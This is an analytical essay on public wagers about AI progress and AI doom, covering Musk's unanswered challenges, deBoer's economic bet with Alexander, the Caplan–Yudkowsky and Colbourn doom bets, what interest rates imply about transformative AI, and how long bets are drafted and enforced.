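*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) gives the terms of the bet offered to Musk. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis chose five tests, and Musk would win if AI passed at least three. Four of the tests, on films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs, later appeared in Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

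Technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other supporters soon brought the total to $500,000. According to Duke CE, the offer was at even money. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, next to the one between Kapor and Kurzweil, and a conference offered to stage a debate. Musk didn't reply. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was little more than a hunch.

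In April 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered to bet $1 million, and Damion Hankejh joined him and raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus put the larger sum to Musk in another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no reply either.

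That October, Musk said AI might be able to do anything a human can "possibly within the next year or two." Mind Matters quotes Marcus pointing out that his offer still stood. By September 2026, Musk was predicting superhuman digital work by the end of 2027.

Musk would have lost the 2024 bet as Marcus interpreted it. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took Musk's forecast of AI "smarter than any one human" to mean AI that could do any intellectual work that any human can do. Marcus would then have needed only one counterexample to win, and he wrote that he wouldn't take the bet either if he were Musk. But the forecast could also mean AI that is smarter overall, which is an easier standard to meet but a much vaguer one.

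AI will probably pass the 2022 bet's tests on novels and proofs, so Musk would now need only one more success, in films, programming or cooking, by the deadline. If that deadline were the end of 2029, he would probably be the favorite. He ignored this bet, which he might well have won, as well as one he would have lost, which suggests that his chance of winning had little to do with his silence.

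### deBoer's offer to Alexander

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy within three years. He listed 17 conditions for a "normal" economy and said he would win only if all of them held on February 14, 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes his reason for using economic statistics. DeBoer wrote that terms like AGI are fuzzy and "let people move the goalposts endlessly," while a real revolution should show up in jobs, wages and productivity.

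Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists all 17 conditions. A second market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal*, has a separate price for each. Eight of them show how wide the limits are:

| Condition for deBoer to win | Market's probability |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
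| S&P 500 is no more than 60% below or 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Professional and business services have lost no more than 35% of their jobs | 87% |
| Real GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers have together lost no more than 45% of their jobs | 85% |
| Productivity has grown no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
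| No single occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

Alexander thought the deadline was too early. "My median for AGI is more like early 2030s," he wrote in a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He added that effects this large might take a few more years, and offered to make the same bet for 2036.

deBoer had described Alexander as a signatory of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, so he may have expected him to accept an early date. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), Alexander explained that the scenario's authors had described the single most likely course of events, which can come earlier than the median. In one of their updated forecasts, the most likely date for an AI that could automate coding was 2027 or 2028, while the median was 2029 or 2030. Someone with that forecast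 could easily think that the economy would still look normal in February 2029.

In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer called the counteroffer a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Some people had made bold claims, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. But Alexander's own forecast was slower and gave him no reason to accept a bet suited to Suleyman's.

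### Seventeen ways to lose

deBoer would lose if even one condition failed. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding and they were all independent, his chance of winning would be

0.9^17 ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

Multiplying the actual prices on Manifold gives an even lower figure, about 8 percent, yet traders there put the chance that all 17 would hold at 61 percent. The two sets of prices come from different days.

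The gap arises because the conditions are far from independent. Nearly all of them hold if the economy stays roughly normal, and several probably fail together if something enormous happens. In the extreme case, the conditions could fail only through a single upheaval that broke all 17. If that upheaval had a 10 percent chance of happening, the whole set would have a 90 percent chance of holding, the same as each condition alone.

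Given the prices of the separate conditions, the probability that all 17 hold could be almost anything up to 71 percent, the price of the least likely one. Traders priced the full set at 61 percent, close to that maximum, so they were treating the conditions mostly as one question about whether the economy would stay normal.

That weakest condition was also the worst drafted, because deBoer didn't specify whether a "category" meant one of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 23 major groups of workers or one of its many narrower occupations. According to a reader of Arnold Kling's Substack, the smallest major group, farming, has about a million workers. Halving it in three years would be extraordinary, but AI could plausibly halve a small occupation such as translation. Kling called the condition rash for this reason and otherwise gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning.

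The terms could therefore reward the wrong person. If unemployment reached 17 percent and the other conditions held, deBoer would win even though the economy would be in terrible shape. If translators lost half their jobs and nothing else changed, Alexander might win. One Manifold trader refused to bet on the question because neither result would be meaningful.

In the comments on Kling's post, deBoer said he had made the limits so wide because unemployment had reached about 15 percent during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI, and he didn't want to lose the bet because of another such disaster. A commenter suggested excluding catastrophes that AI had not mainly caused. But then somebody would have to decide what had caused a depression, which could be as hard to settle as the origin of COVID-19.

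If deBoer meant even odds, Alexander needed more than a 50 percent chance that at least one condition would fail to expect a profit. The market's price implied a 39 percent chance, so he would have lost $1,100 on average. At that probability, a fair bet would have had Alexander stake about $3,200 against deBoer's $5,000.

### Which reasons fit which case?

The terms best explain Alexander's refusal. A similar case arose later in 2026, after he wrote that there was a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027. He defined AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader said that employment in those jobs should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet in which Alexander would lose $1,000 or gain $3,000.

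Those odds match a 25 percent chance of AGI, but the bet was about employment. Alexander had separately given a 25 percent chance that AI would be doing half of the jobs within three years of becoming able to do them. If the two chances are independent, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and adoption that fast is about 6 percent (0.25 × 0.25). To break even, he would have needed a 25 percent chance of employment collapsing even sooner than that. A reply that appears to be his added that employment might not collapse at all, because AI already wrote more than 90 percent of code and the market for programmers had barely changed.

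For Musk, the size of the stakes matters more. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called $500,000 "chump change" for him. It is the same share of a $200 billion fortune as 25 cents is of $100,000. Musk could easily afford to lose the bet, but he would also gain almost nothing by winning, so the money gave him little reason even to read the terms.

The stakes could be lopsided in deBoer's bet too. One of Kling's readers pointed out that if AI transformed the economy and Alexander owned shares, he could gain far more than $5,000 from those shares. The reader thought reputation was the real stake.

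A challenger can also gain publicity even if nobody accepts the bet. Within a couple of hours of the 2022 offer, Marcus's newsletter had close to 10,000 views. deBoer said he was hoping to "get a little juice" by challenging Alexander, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten noted. This doesn't make either offer insincere, since both men were prepared to lose money. But the person challenged may not want to give a critic more publicity, and in Musk's case that explanation is at least as plausible as fear of losing.

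The lack of an agreed judge is a better excuse for ignoring the 2024 challenge than the 2022 one. A reader of Marcus's newsletter asked how anyone would get Musk to admit that a system wasn't real AGI, and suggested an objective benchmark. In 2022 Marcus had provided five fairly concrete tests, and Long Bets could have ruled on any disagreement. deBoer needed a judge less because he used official statistics, although some of these, such as the Gini coefficient, come out only once a year and well after the period they cover.

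Having to tie up money for years does not explain any of these cases well. It would hardly have bothered Musk. It might matter more to deBoer if he accepted Alexander's date of 2036, because $5,000 invested at 7 percent would grow to about $9,800 in ten years. The two could avoid that cost by each keeping his own money until the bet was settled, but a commenter on deBoer's Substack warned that collecting would be difficult.

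Some people accept bets despite a long wait for the result. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on AI and the world economy that runs until the end of 2044. He and Karnofsky spent about a month negotiating its wording. Marcus and Brundage also adapted their terms to suit both sides, partly by leaving out areas that Brundage had followed less closely. Musk and Alexander, by contrast, were publicly offered terms that had already been written.

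Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer also had complete terms, but it found two takers because any reader who liked the odds could accept it, whereas only Musk can accept a challenge addressed to him.

### When is silence evidence?

Musk may still have stayed silent because he doubted his own claim, especially in 2024, when his forecast was so strong that even Marcus wouldn't have bet on it. But the silence is very weak evidence of doubt, because Musk would probably ignore most challenges from critics whatever he believed.

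Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Musk sincerely believes a forecast, and that Musk would ignore a bet on it 95 percent of the time if he were sincere and 99 percent if he weren't. After Musk ignores the bet, the chance that he is sincere falls only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or about 49 percent.

Now suppose someone who bets regularly would ignore a well-written offer 40 percent of the time if they were sincere and 90 percent of the time if they weren't. The same calculation gives a 31 percent chance that someone who ignores the offer is sincere. A commenter on deBoer's Substack made this point without the numbers. Among traders, who bet all day, a sudden refusal looks suspicious, but most people have never agreed to that norm.

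Musk does bet occasionally. According to his former friend Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, the two made a bet early in the COVID-19 pandemic (Fortune, 2025). Musk staked $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would have fewer than 35,000 cases. At those stakes, he needed about a 99.9 percent chance of winning to break even. Harris says he suggested a limit of 3.5 million cases, but Musk insisted on 35,000. A few weeks later the country had 35,000 deaths. Harris texted Musk to ask whether 35,000 deaths plus 600,000 cases was more than 35,000 cases, and got no answer.

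If Harris's account is right, that silence is much stronger evidence than Musk's silence toward Marcus, because Musk had already accepted the terms, the numbers were public, and the message came from a friend. It suggests that he didn't want to admit losing, but it doesn't show what he believed when he made the bet.

We can learn more from a counteroffer than from silence. If Alexander's offer for 2036 was at even odds and he expected to profit from it, he thought it more likely than not that at least one of deBoer's conditions would fail by then. deBoer objected to the longer period, but his reluctance is as hard to interpret as anyone else's. He might have doubted that the economy would stay normal for ten years, or just worried that a longer bet left more time for a war or another pandemic.

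## How can anyone bet on the end of the world?

Someone who correctly predicts human extinction can't collect on a bet about it. The usual solution is for the person who doubts the catastrophe to pay first and get the money back with a premium if the world survives. This works as a contract, but it is so similar to a loan that it shows little about how likely either side thinks the catastrophe is. The alternative is to bet on something that should happen sooner, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did after looking for nearer-term predictions they disagreed on.

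Writing on Econlib in 2012, the economist Garett Jones called payment in advance an "uninsurance policy." The person who expects the disaster collects money now and pays out only if it doesn't happen, whereas an ordinary insurer collects premiums and pays out after a disaster.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky's terms

The best-known bet of this kind grew out of an argument between Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky. Caplan had challenged people who worry about one particular catastrophe to explain why it scares them more than all the others. Caplan (2016) reports that Yudkowsky replied with a list of claims about dangerous AI and asked Caplan which of them he denied.

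Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet in January 2017, and Caplan (2017) published the terms in Yudkowsky's wording. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "the world has not been ended by nonaligned AI" by the start of 2030. Nonaligned AI is, roughly, AI that is outside human control and doesn't share human values.

Caplan wins if "biological humans" are still "running around on the surface of the Earth." He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AGI they control to end the world, though he would be dead and unable to collect. Caplan noted that, for this reason, he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir owes the money, provided the heir inherits more than $200.

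Yudkowsky explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit both streaks by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part," and added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

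Caplan found the danger fanciful and called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%." If rates after inflation were 5.5 percent, $100 would double in 13 years, and Caplan could earn the same return without betting. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

### The break-even chance of doom

Suppose the person who expects doom (the borrower) receives *X* now and will owe *Y* after *t* years if the world survives. If the borrower puts the chance of doom at *q*, the expected repayment is (1 − *q*) × *Y*. If money earns a real return of *r* a year, having *X* today is worth as much as having *X*(1 + *r*)^*t* at the end. The borrower breaks even when

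(1 − *q*) × *Y* = *X*(1 + *r*)^*t*, which rearranges to *q* = 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)^*t* / *Y*.

For Caplan and Yudkowsky, *X* is 100, *Y* is 200 and *t* is 13. Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of doom is 50 percent when money earns nothing, 35 percent at a 2 percent return, and only 6 percent at a 5 percent return. The terms therefore don't show that he thought the world had at best an even chance of reaching 2030, though a reader who saw that the money doubles and forgot about interest could easily conclude that. His own explanation of the bet doesn't support that conclusion either.

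Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of how likely he thought doom was. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, doom would make those savings as worthless as Yudkowsky's debt. He therefore only has to compare the two in a world that survives, where the bet is a good deal if it pays more than his other investments would. He could have accepted the same terms even if he had put the chance of doom at 90 percent. His estimate matters only if he would otherwise have spent the money and enjoyed it before the end.

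Interest matters much less if the predicted date is close. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) studied a religious group that expected the world to end on May 21, 2011, by offering its members a choice between prizes payable before and after that date. Someone certain of the date should prefer even a small early prize to a large late one. Changing the size of the prizes did not seem to affect the believers' choices, which suggests that they were sincere. The researchers supplied the money, so they didn't depend on believers to repay it.

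### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, who thinks AGI would very probably mean doom, has made at least three deals of this kind. The first was with Vasco Grilo, who had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare charities. Grilo estimated the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He realized that a bet with someone very worried about AI could raise money for animals.

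Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo gave €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation in January 2028.

*Legal template for conditional gift deed* (bruce, 2025) describes a similar deal that a forum user made in March 2025. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 1, 2030.

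Three of the deals double the lender's money, but over very different periods:

| Bet | Paid now | Owed later | Years | Break-even chance of doom, 0% return | 2% return | 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 | 50% | about 46% | about 40% |

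For this reason, Caplan considered the new bet a much better deal than the old one. He also argued that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI had developed faster since 2017 than most people expected.

Colbourn's beliefs roughly fit his terms, since he put the chance that doom would mean he never had to repay Grilo at about 50 percent. But he also expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double if the world survived. For a borrower whose money doubles by the deadline, *X*(1 + *r*)^*t* equals *Y* and the break-even chance of doom is zero, so an optimist with Colbourn's portfolio could have made the same bet. Colbourn said his main reasons were to show that he was serious about the danger and to get money to PauseAI, which he thought could do far more good with it in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028.

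An older bet addresses a claim that the 2030 bet leaves out, that people would be very unlikely to survive a nonaligned superintelligent AI. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates such an AI and the world is *not* destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if that combination has a 1 percent chance. The terms don't cover when such an AI will arrive.

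### Will the borrower repay?

Jones wrote that the obstacle to getting rich this way "isn't the apocalypse, it's your own trustworthiness." He guessed that someone borrowing $1 for 12 years could offer to repay $2 with collateral, but might have to offer $4 without it. Those repayments work out to annual interest of about 6 percent and 12 percent.

The borrower benefits from being right only by using the money before the world ends, while the lender wants the borrower to have enough left to repay if it doesn't. Collateral protects the lender but can defeat the borrower's purpose. One commenter told Colbourn that if he had to lock up €20,000 to get €10,000 for PauseAI, he could do more for PauseAI by giving it some of his own money directly. Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about an even chance of surviving.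 He would give up much less by pledging an asset he already intended to keep.

He had trouble finding a good way to pledge anything. He owned a rental house but had heard that a contract using it as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable. An escrow agent would need both sides' trust and would tie up the money. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices crashed. bruce published a legal template for a written promise to pay but warned that it might not be enforceable.

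Grilo mostly had to trust Colbourn to repay him. He calculated that €10,000 invested in global stocks would grow to about €12,000 over the period, so he needed to expect at least 60 percent of the €20,000 back to do as well. He expected 90 percent. Since he thought extinction was almost impossible, practically all of the other 10 percent must have come from doubts about repayment.

Even modest doubts about repayment matter over a long period. Assuming the world survives, an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky repays Caplan lowers Caplan's expected return from 5.5 percent a year to 3.7 percent. One of Caplan's readers thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

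Small stakes reduce the temptation to default, but they also make a bet less impressive. Another reader pointed out that $100 over 13 years was trivial compared with either man's income. Colbourn said he was willing to bet up to $250,000, selling the house if necessary. A bet that large would be a better sign of conviction, but the lender would also have much more to lose.

### Why not take out a loan?

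In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from a mortgage, which nobody would have to repay after the end of the world either. He thought that without the public debate, it was "really just a loan." iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that getting $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is the same as borrowing at 7.18 percent a year and paying all the interest at the end.

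This creates a problem for the break-even formula, which compares taking the bet with doing nothing. If the borrower can also get a bank loan on similar terms, the cheaper of the two is better whatever the chance of doom. Colbourn's deal with Grilo costs him about 21 percent a year above inflation. Commenter Zach Stein-Perlman argued that he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000 after four years, which is about 11 percent a year. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate might rise above 15 percent. A private loan also wouldn't have attracted attention to his cause.

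Another commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a statement of belief when the real aim is publicity. Colbourn was open about his motives, but readers can't tell how much of the 21 percent he was paying for the publicity.

Caplan argued more broadly in 2026 that people who took their fear of AI doom seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and said he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. This argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years. But someone who puts the chance at 20 percent over four years should accept an annual interest rate only about 6 percentage points higher than usual. By their own estimate, they also have an 80 percent chance of having to live with the debt. Most loans require payments from the start, and the exceptions, known as balloon loans, usually require land or a house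 as security.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Under Yudkowsky's terms, he would still owe Caplan $200 if AI killed 99 percent of humanity and the survivors lived above ground. bruce's deal addresses this by requiring more than a billion people to be alive on each payment date. A reader offered to make the same deal with a threshold of 5 billion, but doubted the change would matter much, because a disaster that killed 3 billion people would probably kill most of the rest.

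Money could also lose its importance because everyone became very rich. iter.ca treats this as equivalent to doom for the bet, because a borrower would hardly notice repaying $200. Someone who expects AI to make everyone very rich might therefore like Yudkowsky's side of the bet as much as someone who expects extinction.

Holden Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. His bet with Caplan, which Caplan calls "Feast-or-Famine", was designed for this uncertainty, so Karnofsky can win in either case. The bet needs no payment in advance as long as both men would survive a bad outcome and could still use the money.

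### Do interest rates already contain the bet?

If enough people expected doom and borrowed accordingly, interest rates would rise. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low rates were therefore evidence against the early arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that either causes human extinction or makes the economy grow explosively. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be rich soon. In both cases they lend less and want to borrow more. The standard equation is

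*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future, partly because they might die before it comes, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent.

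Their extinction example is a one-year version of the doom bet. If there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year, a person who borrows $10 at zero interest would repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the interest rate reaches 100 percent, which makes the debt $20.

Chow and colleagues then put forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra into a model. They assumed that transformative AI had a 2 percent chance of arriving each year until 2030 and a 4 percent chance each year after that, with a 15 percent chance of causing extinction when it arrived. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent with no prospect of such AI. The actual US rate was 1.6 percent. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have put the model's rate 13 percentage points above the no-AI figure.

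They concluded that either investors saw little chance of transformative AI within ten years, or the market was badly wrong and anyone who knew better should borrow or bet against government bonds. Even if the theory is right, interest rates can't show whether investors fear AI or welcome it. In the model, raising the chance of extinction from zero to 100 percent raised the interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

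There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had learned something definite about their own lives, while bond investors would have to act on a disputed forecast about everyone's lives.

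One reader of Chow and colleagues' argument doubted that bond traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. If nobody with enough money has thought about a question, prices can't reflect the answer. Others replied that traders have a large incentive to look for important facts they have missed. A commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues disputed that incentive, arguing that no analyst gets paid for finding out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent.

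An investor who bets against bonds because they expect doom profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. Chow and colleagues accepted that a sudden catastrophe could prevent this, but noted that borrowing to spend now doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. Borrowing therefore gives an individual a way to bet on doom, but one person's borrowing is far too small to move world interest rates. Low rates are therefore better evidence that most savers don't expect doom than that the best-informed investors have ruled it out.

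Economists also disagree about whether rates should rise. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), pointed out that AI might make future goods so much better that a dollar would be worth more later, which is a reason to save. Chow and colleagues themselves noted that disasters short of extinction probably lower rates, because people save as a precaution. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before it arrived. He later used a different model, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), and found that the rate on safe assets could fall to near zero even as growth rose from 2 to 11 percent.

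The best direct evidence so far fits the falling-rate models better. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major AI releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

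In the simplest model, this would mean that progress in AI led investors to expect slightly slower growth, or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about a tenth of a percentage point. Both seem odd reactions to good news about AI's capabilities. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI enriching wealthy households that save a lot, or improving the government's finances and so making its bonds safer. Their results are good evidence that AI news affects bond prices, but also make it hard to treat a low interest rate as a sign that investors expect AI not to transform the world.

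## How should a long wager be drafted, judged and enforced?

A long bet is safest when it depends on a number that someone else already publishes and the bettors agree at the start what to do if that number is late, wrong or discontinued. William MacAskill and Benjamin Moll's bet on US economic growth does most of this well. Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch also based their bet on an AI crash on published numbers, but within months a crash could no longer be detected from those numbers.

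### The growth bet, clause by clause

MacAskill, Moll and their three fellow bettors have no signed contract. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* is a summary of what they agreed in posts on X in August 2026. Most of its clauses deal with a problem that the bettors could foresee:

| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| One series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis measures output per person | Each side picking the statistic that suits it |
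| Growth counts only from the highest earlier level | A win for a rebound from a recession |
| The population includes only human beings | A change in official statistics that counts AI systems as people |
| A result between 14.5 and 15.5 percent waits for the bureau's third estimate | A small error in an early estimate deciding the bet |
| Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet | The loser asking for the money back |
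| Stakes rise with US consumer prices | Inflation shrinking the payment |
| Each bettor owes money only within a pairing | One bettor having to cover another's debt |
| A neutral arbiter decides disputes | Deadlock if the bureau drops the series |

Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a deep recession and returns to 100 a year later. Output has grown by 17.6 percent in a year, but MacAskill's side doesn't win, because output is no higher than before the recession. MacAskill's side would win only if output reached 115, which would take 35 percent growth within a year from the bottom of the recession.

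The rules on revisions slightly favor MacAskill's side, which wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. A first estimate of 15.6 percent would settle the bet even if the bureau later cut it to 13. Moll's side gets no similar benefit from an estimate that is too low, because a later release can correct it while the bet is still open. The rules may also conflict if the third estimate for a quarter is 14.9 percent and the bureau raises it to 15.7 a year later. MacAskill's side would win under the general rule, but the rule for close calls seems to make the third estimate final.

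MacAskill and Moll haven't chosen an arbiter for their bet, so they may have to agree on one when they are already arguing. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity "he chooses," and "he" could be either man. The bet lasts more than seven years but has no clause on death, and a debt of up to $200,000 could pass to heirs who never agreed to it. In the doom bets, by contrast, Yudkowsky and Colbourn both made their heirs responsible for their debts.

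The 15 percent threshold is a compromise too. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world growth of more than 30 percent a year, and notes that growth per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also uses a 30 percent threshold. A lower threshold makes the bet more useful because skeptics win in fewer extraordinary outcomes. But Moll would still win even with a year of 14 percent growth, about seven times the normal rate.

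In an earlier bet with Ted Sanders, which Caplan describes, Matthew Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Counting energy use could reveal an industrial boom that the output statistics missed, but it also gives Barnett an extra chance to win by accident.

### What if the losers might not pay?

The growth bet breaks even at a 20 percent chance of explosive growth. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Alex Tabarrok thought both sides meant what they said and would side with Moll, so he presumably puts the chance below 20 percent.

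The break-even figure of 20 percent holds only if the losers pay. Suppose each side intends to pay but thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that the other will. MacAskill's side then expects to collect 80 percent of $240,000, or $192,000, and breaks even at 60/(60 + 192), which is 23.8 percent. Moll's side expects to collect only $48,000 and breaks even at 48/(48 + 240), or 16.7 percent. Anyone whose estimate falls between those two figures has no reason to take either side. Doubts about payment therefore stop people with fairly similar views from betting.

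### A crash that could no longer win the crash bet

Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000 if at least two of these three things happened by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Revenue has since grown far beyond those levels. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026) and Anthropic took in $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). NVIDIA announced data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25.

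| Company | Threshold in the bet | Latest quarter | Time to earn the threshold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.6 billion a year | $10 billion | 15 days |
| Anthropic | $400 million a year | $17 billion | 2 days |
| Nvidia data centers | $8.5 billion a quarter | $107.6 billion | 7 days |

The annual thresholds were a mistake whatever the numbers, because a company's total for the year can't fall. Once OpenAI had earned $1.6 billion in 2026, nothing that happened later in the year could satisfy the first condition. If every customer of all three companies had left on October 1, only the Nvidia condition would have been met, and Remmelt would still have lost. He couldn't have won on the 2025 figures either, because both AI companies earned more than their annual thresholds in the third quarter alone.

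Fixed dollar amounts caused a second problem. In May 2025 a commenter on Remmelt and Abramovitch's announcement pointed out that the terms seemed to require revenue to fall by at least half. By late 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue would have had to fall by 92 percent, and OpenAI's by 96 percent from its current rate. Remmelt and Abramovitch could have used a previous peak, as the growth bet did, and defined a crash as a quarter with revenue, say, 50 percent below its highest earlier level. That test would not have become harder to meet as the companies grew.

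It still wouldn't have measured the collapse in investment that Remmelt expected. He and Abramovitch considered several measures and found a weakness in each. A large deal by a company such as SpaceX could distort total venture capital investment. A small top-up could trigger a threshold for the size of a company's next funding round. Remmelt worried that Anthropic's executives would accept a lower valuation only if they had no choice. Abramovitch suggested the share of AI companies among the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, but Remmelt thought Y Combinator was so enthusiastic about AI that it would be among the last to give up on it.

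Remmelt would probably have lost on those measures too. One option was a valuation of Anthropic below $30 billion, and in November 2026 the company was seeking one of $1.4 trillion. He reasoned that heavy losses would drive investors away. OpenAI's losses have widened, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, but investors were still willing to value it at $1.25 trillion.

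Writing down what each person would pay is safer than writing a ratio, because the ratio can be wrong. Remmelt originally offered $3,125 against $25,000 and called this 1:7, which would imply a break-even probability of 12.5 percent for a crash. But those sums are 1:8, which implies 11.1 percent.

### What is a fully self-driving car?

The programmer John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, have bet $10,000 for charity on driverless cars. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030.

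The engineering standard SAE J3016 grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A level 4 car drives itself only in certain places or conditions, while a level 5 car has no such limits. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Brooks quotes a journalist who describes a level 5 vehicle as one that can travel on any road at any time.

Carmack and Atwood define "major cities" as any of the ten largest in the United States. This fits awkwardly with level 5, which requires a car that can drive anywhere, though the list may only describe where customers must be able to get a ride. If a taxi company ran driverless cars throughout Phoenix and nowhere else, Carmack could argue that he had won because Phoenix is on the list, and Atwood could argue that the cars fell short of level 5. Such a dispute is realistic, since Waymo already sells driverless rides in parts of several large American cities.

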